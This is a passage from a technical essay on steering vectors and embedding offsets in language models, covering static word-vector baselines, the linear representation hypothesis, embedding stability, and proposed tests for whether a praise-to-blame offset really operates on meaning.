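| Pain and control sentences, natural wording (AUC) | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Pain and control sentences, fixed template (AUC) | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Cosine of pain with fear, original method | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cosine of pain with fear, both minus neutral sentences | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Cosine of pain with sadness, original method | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.38 |

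Counting keywords gave an AUC of only 0.73 on the naturally worded sentences, so a keyword test would have greatly underestimated how much the wording explained.

The two rows for fear show how much the cosine between two directions depends on what one subtracts. Suppose neutral sentences have the mean vector n, fear sentences n + d + f, and pain sentences n + d + p, where d is the distress that fear and pain share, f is specific to fear, and p is specific to pain. Let d have length 2 and f and p length 1, all at right angles to one another. Subtracting the neutral mean gives d + f for fear and d + p for pain, which have a cosine of 4/5. But if the controls for pain are just as distressing as the pain sentences, their mean is n + d, and subtracting it leaves only p, which has a cosine of 0 with d + f.

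Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that three of the five control categories in the original method were distressing, so a low cosine between pain and fear was partly a result of the method. They conclude that pain shares a large component with fear and negative emotion, and that a distinct component remains after the shared part is removed. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors.

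Barenholtz also tested emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. Those stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories, covering twelve emotions, that another model had written under the same instructions. Averaged static vectors separated each emotion from the others with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Using them to choose among all twelve emotions gave the right answer 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess.

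Banning the word *desperate* doesn't remove the words that usually appear near it. In one of the original examples, the character has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested. Even a direction made only from the static vectors of the emotion words, without any stories, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

### What the language models add

Some of the language models' advantage comes from separating the same sentences better. The gap is wider when the controls are intense positive experiences. Averaged static word vectors separated pain from these with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, while Tagliabue and colleagues report that the pain direction separated them in every model. Averaged word vectors also can't handle cases where one quantity changes but the wording hardly does, which Sofroniew and colleagues tested in Claude.

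In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran the static control themselves and got similar AUCs, 0.84 to 0.88. They then tested conversations in which a user either mistreats the model or describes their own suffering. In the language models, mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. In four static embeddings, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

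They also rewrote insults so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". This hardly changes the average of the static vectors, but the score on the pain direction rose only about half as far above neutral conversations as it did for the original insults. The models' internal vectors therefore contain some information about who the insult is about.

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that statistical correlations between words can't explain these results, which is too strong if it covers every kind of word association. Barenholtz describes averaged static vectors as a lower bound on what word associations alone can support. When these vectors fail a test, that shows that the model uses context, but not that it represents pain in any deeper sense.

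This control can't be used in causal experiments, because an average of word vectors doesn't write text or make choices that an added direction could change. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to language models while the models completed sentences about putting receipts in a drawer or filling in a form. The models began to write about being worthless or a failure, and hardly ever about bodily pain. Random vectors of the same length changed the models' choices, such as whether to delete a user's photos, much less than the pain vector did.

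Such results show that later layers respond to the direction, but not which part of a mixed vector causes the response. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that correctly detect a concept but suppress it when added. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that difference-of-means vectors can separate two sets of examples and still fail to change the output, because they aren't aligned with the directions that determine the model's next word.

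### How reliably does adding a vector change the tone?

Steering means adding a difference vector to a model's hidden states while it writes. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) produced 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and showed the intended concept.

Difference-of-means vectors succeeded 16 to 22% of the time. These figures include results at strengths that were clearly too weak or too strong, so a well-tuned vector would do better. But the best strength varied a lot between concepts and somewhat between prompts, so no single strength suits them all. The concepts ranged from using emojis to sounding like a caring friend, and few were about approval.

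Experiments on emotional tone show clearer effects, at least on average. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama along their valence axis on 130 neutral prompts, the average valence of the text, scored automatically from 1 to 5, rose by up to 0.75 or fell by up to 0.73. But on another set of prompts, the strongest negative steering made 84 to 94% of the outputs abnormal, compared with under 2% at less than half that strength. Broken text may therefore account for part of the largest drop in valence.

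Steering valence in either direction also raised the text's arousal, or emotional intensity. Sun and colleagues had made the valence and arousal axes exactly perpendicular, so the angle between them gave no reason to expect this side effect. They suggest the cause is in language itself, since people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing. Steering along one direction can therefore change a second attribute of the text even when the two directions are perpendicular.

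Steering towards the negative can also be harder than steering towards the positive. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write one sentence at a time and steered it towards joy or anger with equal strength. Three people rated 80 of the sentences from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which:

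| Steered towards | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The raters agreed closely, and the direction clearly changed the valence. But the angry sentences were mostly garbled, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words, so they didn't read like a fluent writer's disapproval. Choi and Weber suggest that the vector may push the model into states it never encounters in ordinary text, or that later training has made negative emotions harder to express. They tested only one strength, so a weaker one might have produced better sentences.

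Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found a similar trade-off when they steered the sentiment and other properties of summaries. Strong steering caused repetition and factual errors. Asking for the property in the prompt preserved quality but gave weaker control, and combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best compromise. The factual errors are a serious problem for evaluative language, where steering should make a summary more critical without changing its description of the facts.

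A vector's average effect can also hide inputs on which it does nothing or has the opposite effect. Earlier studies had found this problem for many behaviours. In tests on 36 behaviours, Braun found that vectors were more reliable when the individual differences used to build them were more parallel. This measure of parallelism closely resembles offset concentration, so a measure developed for word pairs is useful inside language models too. Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of examples were well separated along the vector.

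But perfect separation doesn't guarantee that a difference vector captures only the intended concept. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, used essays from a psychology experiment in which people wrote about either a time they felt grateful or their morning routine. The difference between the mean hidden states reflects gratitude, but also the essay's topic and the wording of the instructions. A second vector came from essays about having no control over a situation and essays about being in control. For both pairs, a simple classifier told the two kinds of essay apart perfectly at every layer tested, so its accuracy couldn't help choose the layer at which to add the vector.

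Llama 3.1 8B then answered questionnaires in the role of 100 different people. At one strength, the gratitude vector raised reported gratitude about as much as having the model write the essay first, and higher strengths overshot. The lack-of-control vector overshot even at the weakest of four strengths, while steering in the opposite direction had a much smaller effect. Skipping the essay without adding a vector raised reported fatigue as much as writing about a loss of control did. Without that comparison, one could easily attribute an effect of the changed prompt to the vector.

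Du and colleagues' second experiment came closest to changing one aspect of a text while checking that another stayed fixed. They steered Llama between tones, such as formal and casual, after removing any overlap between the tone vector and the shared sentiment direction. Another language model chose the steered text for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and whether the outcome was good or bad stayed the same in 150 of 152 texts. However, they selected the layer and strength in advance for this one task, and they changed style rather than judgment. They didn't try making a text more disapproving while keeping its style and facts the same, which would be closer to turning *thrifty* into *stingy*.

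## What tests must an offset pass before it can be read as an operation on meaning?

Du and colleagues could say that their vector changed the tone of a text because they also checked that the outcome it described stayed the same. Calling *pig-headed* minus *firm* an operation that turns praise into blame requires similar evidence. It is a stronger claim than saying that the offset points roughly from good words to bad ones, and it commits one to five things:

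- A stated set of words. The offset should apply to words of praise that have a critical counterpart, such as *thrifty*, and one must be able to pick out those words before seeing the results. *Carburettor* isn't one of them.
- A predictable result. *Thrifty* should become *stingy*, or another word that people accept as a criticism of the same habit.
- A size that means something. Half the offset should give a milder criticism than the whole, and twice the offset a harsher one.
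- An inverse. Subtracting the offset from *stingy* should give *thrifty*. Since (w + d) − d = w for any vectors, the test has to start from the actual vector for *stingy*, not from the point that the addition reached.
- No change to other attributes, such as how informal the word is or what behaviour it describes.

### Sharing a direction, reading a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three claims that researchers often treat as one: that the word pairs for a concept share a direction, that a linear calculation can recover the concept from a model's internal state, and that adding a vector changes only that concept. Evidence that many word pairs have similar offsets doesn't establish all three.

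They study a language model's last layer, where a vector λ represents the text so far and each possible next word y has a fixed output vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), so

log [P(*stingy*) / P(*thrifty*)] = λ · (γ(*stingy*) − γ(*thrifty*))

If the first claim holds, and the differences for all praise–blame pairs are positive multiples of one direction g, then the sign of λ · g shows whether the model leans towards the criticism or the compliment in every pair. The first claim therefore implies the second, at least for choices within a pair.

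Testing an offset requires word pairs that differ in only one respect, which are hard to find. To represent the change from common to uncommon words, Park and colleagues used synonyms such as *bad* and *terrible*, but *terrible* is also a harsher judgment.

The third claim needs a stricter test. Adding a vector s to λ changes the log odds above by s · (γ(*stingy*) − γ(*thrifty*)). To change blame alone, s must have a positive dot product with g and a zero dot product with every other concept's direction. Suppose blame has the direction g = (1, 0) and informality has h = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g makes the next word more critical, but it also makes it more informal, because g · h = 0.6. Adding s = (1, −0.75) changes blame by the same amount and leaves informality unchanged, because s · h = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Changing blame alone therefore requires a different direction from g, which is the best direction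 for reading blame.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues reconcile the claims by changing what counts as perpendicular. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language can in *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. A *causal inner product* replaces the dot product u · v with u · Mv, where the matrix M makes the result zero for the directions of any two separable concepts. In the example, M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Then g · Mh = 0, and Mg = (1, −0.75), the vector that changes blame alone.

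With the right M, one list of word pairs is enough for all three purposes, because the pairs give g, which measures the concept, and Mg, which changes it. The proof requires each concept to have enough separable partners that their directions and its own together span the whole space. Vectors in Llama-2-7B, the model tested, have 4,096 entries, so each concept would need 4,095 partners.

Since no one could list that many, Park and colleagues estimate M from the vocabulary. They assume that a randomly drawn word's value for one concept is independent of its value for a separable one. This still leaves one free number per dimension. They set these numbers to 1, without a principle that favours this choice. M is then the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors, and using it amounts to whitening them.

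The assumption is doubtful for blame. If insults are more often slang than compliments are, knowing that a word expresses disapproval helps predict whether it is informal, even though a speaker can vary the two freely. Philosophers who think that evaluation and description are inseparable would also deny that a speaker can change the judgment in *cruel* without changing its description.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each concept, they measured how far each word pair's offset lay along the average of the other pairs' offsets, then did the same for 100,000 random word pairs. The concept's own pairs were clearly better aligned with the average than the random pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

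They also added the male-to-female vector to contexts such as "Long live the". As the strength rose in steps of 0.1, *king* fell from first place among the likely next words to third, then fifth, then out of the top five, and *queen* or *Queen* took first place. The steady change is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding any vector at the last layer changes the log odds between any two words in proportion to the strength. The better evidence is that the odds of *queen* against *king* rose while the odds of *King* against *king* stayed about the same.

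### Objections to the geometry

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. They repeated experiments from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the method to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. After whitening, words for joy were about perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Meaningless categories, including one containing *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*, gave similar results, and so did vectors from an untrained model.

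Random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated, unless related concepts have cosines well away from zero. Park and colleagues have some evidence that they do, since the directions for different verb forms overlapped, as did those for different language pairs. The objection doesn't affect their results on *king* and *queen*, because those concern the model's output.

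The theory also covers only the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in middle layers, such as the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. They argue that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and state whether the model merely contains the information or also uses it. Otherwise a researcher can dismiss any failure by saying that the claim was only about some concepts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) likewise treat storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly as separate assumptions in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, and prove that non-linear reading can achieve more than linear reading.

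Another objection, which also applies to word2vec, is that training does not determine whether two offsets are parallel. Word2vec's training depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. If one multiplies the second entry of every word vector by 5 and divides the second entry of every context vector by 5, all those products stay the same, so the new embedding fits the text equally well. But two offsets of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), which have a cosine of 0.92, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

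Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which measurements survive a linear transformation of the embedding space. Equal offsets remain equal under any invertible transformation. Cosines survive only if the transformation preserves angles, and the strength of an added vector keeps its meaning only if lengths are preserved too. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that cosines needn't be arbitrary in practice, because the usual training method favours a geometry in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular. But Yao and colleagues conclude that anyone who generalises from one model's geometry must show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

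### Would another training run give the same direction?

Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured this kind of stability for static embeddings. They used four training methods and six small corpora, including newspaper sections, Reddit forums and court opinions. For each combination, they trained 50 models in each of three ways:

- on the same documents in the same order, which shows how much the method's own randomness matters;
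- on the same documents in a shuffled order;
- on a *bootstrap sample*, made by drawing documents at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.

Shuffling the documents added little variation, but resampling them increased it for all four methods. For word2vec vectors trained on opinions from a US appeals court, one sample gave *viability*, *abortion* and *fetus* among the ten nearest neighbours of *pregnancy*. Another gave *stepfather*, *throat* and *jaw*, and the two lists had no word in common. A researcher with only one of these models could have drawn a confident conclusion about how judges think of pregnancy. Other results were steadier. In GloVe vectors trained on a science forum, *selection* was the nearest neighbour of *evolution* in all seven printed samples, although the words below it changed.

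Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over many bootstrap samples, and found that about 20 were enough. Variation was greater when they used only a fifth of each corpus, so it should be smaller for vectors trained on billions of words. But rare words remain a problem, and *pig-headed* is much rarer than *firm*.

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) estimates this uncertainty without retraining. If GloVe's context vectors are held fixed, finding a word's vector is a weighted regression, so the standard formula for regression errors applies. A word's position is less certain when it has fewer co-occurrences. In vectors trained on American texts from 1900 to 1999, the uncertainty was too large to reliably rank the three health occupations nearest to *doctor*. GloVe also scored above a random baseline on tests of four relations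 between words, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. It was not significant for opposites such as *dull* and *bright* (p = 0.08).

The offset between two words includes the errors in both word vectors. Suppose this combined error is as long as the part that reflects the relation, and that errors are unrelated across pairs and training runs. The same pair's offsets from two runs would then have a cosine of about 0.5, while averages over 50 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.98. Averaging helps less when the errors are related, for example because a few documents contain many of the seed words.

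One can't check whether an offset is stable across training runs by comparing the raw numbers, because each run may rotate the space differently. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (Wendlandt et al., 2018) avoids this problem by measuring the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share. For a good–bad axis, one can compare the same words' scores on the two versions of the axis.

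### Seven tests for a praise-to-blame offset

The tests below need perhaps 100 pairs like *thrifty* and *stingy*, covering many traits. People should first confirm that both words in each pair describe the same behaviour, and list every critical word they would accept as an answer. The researcher should choose the embedding or model, the layer and the pass marks before seeing any results.

1. Search with the input words allowed. Add the offset from one pair to the praise word of another, and find the nearest word in the whole vocabulary. The offset fails if the search returns the start word or another compliment more often than an acceptable criticism. As a guide, equally long offsets need a cosine above 0.5 to pass. An offset that fails can't find words unaided, but it may still be useful as a scale.

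2. Shuffled pairs. Shuffle the blame words and calculate the pairing consistency, as Fournier and colleagues do. A score near 0.5 is a failure. To decide how near is too near, calculate the same score for 100 lists that match the words wrongly from the start, and require the real list to beat at least 95 of them. An offset that fails may still lead from compliments to insults in general.

3. Held-out pairs. Build the average offset without any words about money, then add it to *thrifty*. It is important to leave out the whole trait, because having *frugal* in one set and *thrifty* in the other would make the test too easy. Comparing the held-out offsets with random word pairs would also be too lenient, since any step from a compliment to an insult would pass. A better comparison is with the start word's own neighbours. The offset fails if adding it doesn't move acceptable criticisms up the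 list. Word2vec's offsets for the lexicographic relations in BATS would fail by this standard.

4. Resampled seeds and corpora. Draw the word pairs at random with replacement, rebuild the offset, and repeat. Then train new embeddings on 20 bootstrap samples of the corpus. The offset fails if the criticism it finds for a typical praise word changes in most runs. As a scale, it fails for any two words whose order reverses in more than one run out of 20. Outsiders can't retrain the Google News vectors or a commercial language model, so their conclusions apply only to that one set of vectors, unless other embeddings give the same result.

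5. Unrelated attributes. Choose some attributes that should stay fixed, such as informality and word frequency, and build an axis for each. The offset fails if its cosine with any of them is well above the chance level of about 1/√n. Include a pair of opposites such as joy and sadness as a check on the geometry. If they also look unrelated, as they did after whitening, a low cosine with informality means nothing. People should then judge whether the words that the offset finds keep the description. *Reckless* is a pass for *courageous*, and *cowardly* is a failure.

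6. A static baseline. For a direction inside a language model, repeat the analysis with averaged static vectors, as Barenholtz did for pain. If they separate praise from blame equally well, the result is no evidence that the model does more than associate words. The hardest examples for the baseline are pairs such as "She is thrifty, not stingy" and "She is stingy, not thrifty". Both sentences contain the same words, so their averages are identical and the baseline can only guess. A model's direction fails this version if it also does no better than chance.

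7. An intervention with graded size. Add the direction in a middle layer, where a straight-line response isn't guaranteed, at several positive and negative strengths. Kozlowski and colleagues chose 0.35 of a word vector's length because preliminary tests showed that the output stayed coherent and the word kept its basic meaning, which makes it a reasonable middle value when changing word vectors. Ask the model to describe a man who reuses envelopes and keeps the heating off. Raters who don't know the strength should score each text for disapproval, fluency and whether the facts are the same, and random vectors of equal length should serve as a control. The direction fails if disapproval doesn't rise step by step, if negative strengths don't produce approval, or if the tone changes only once the facts change or the sentences break down. Choi and Weber's garbled angry sentences would fail for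 the last reason.
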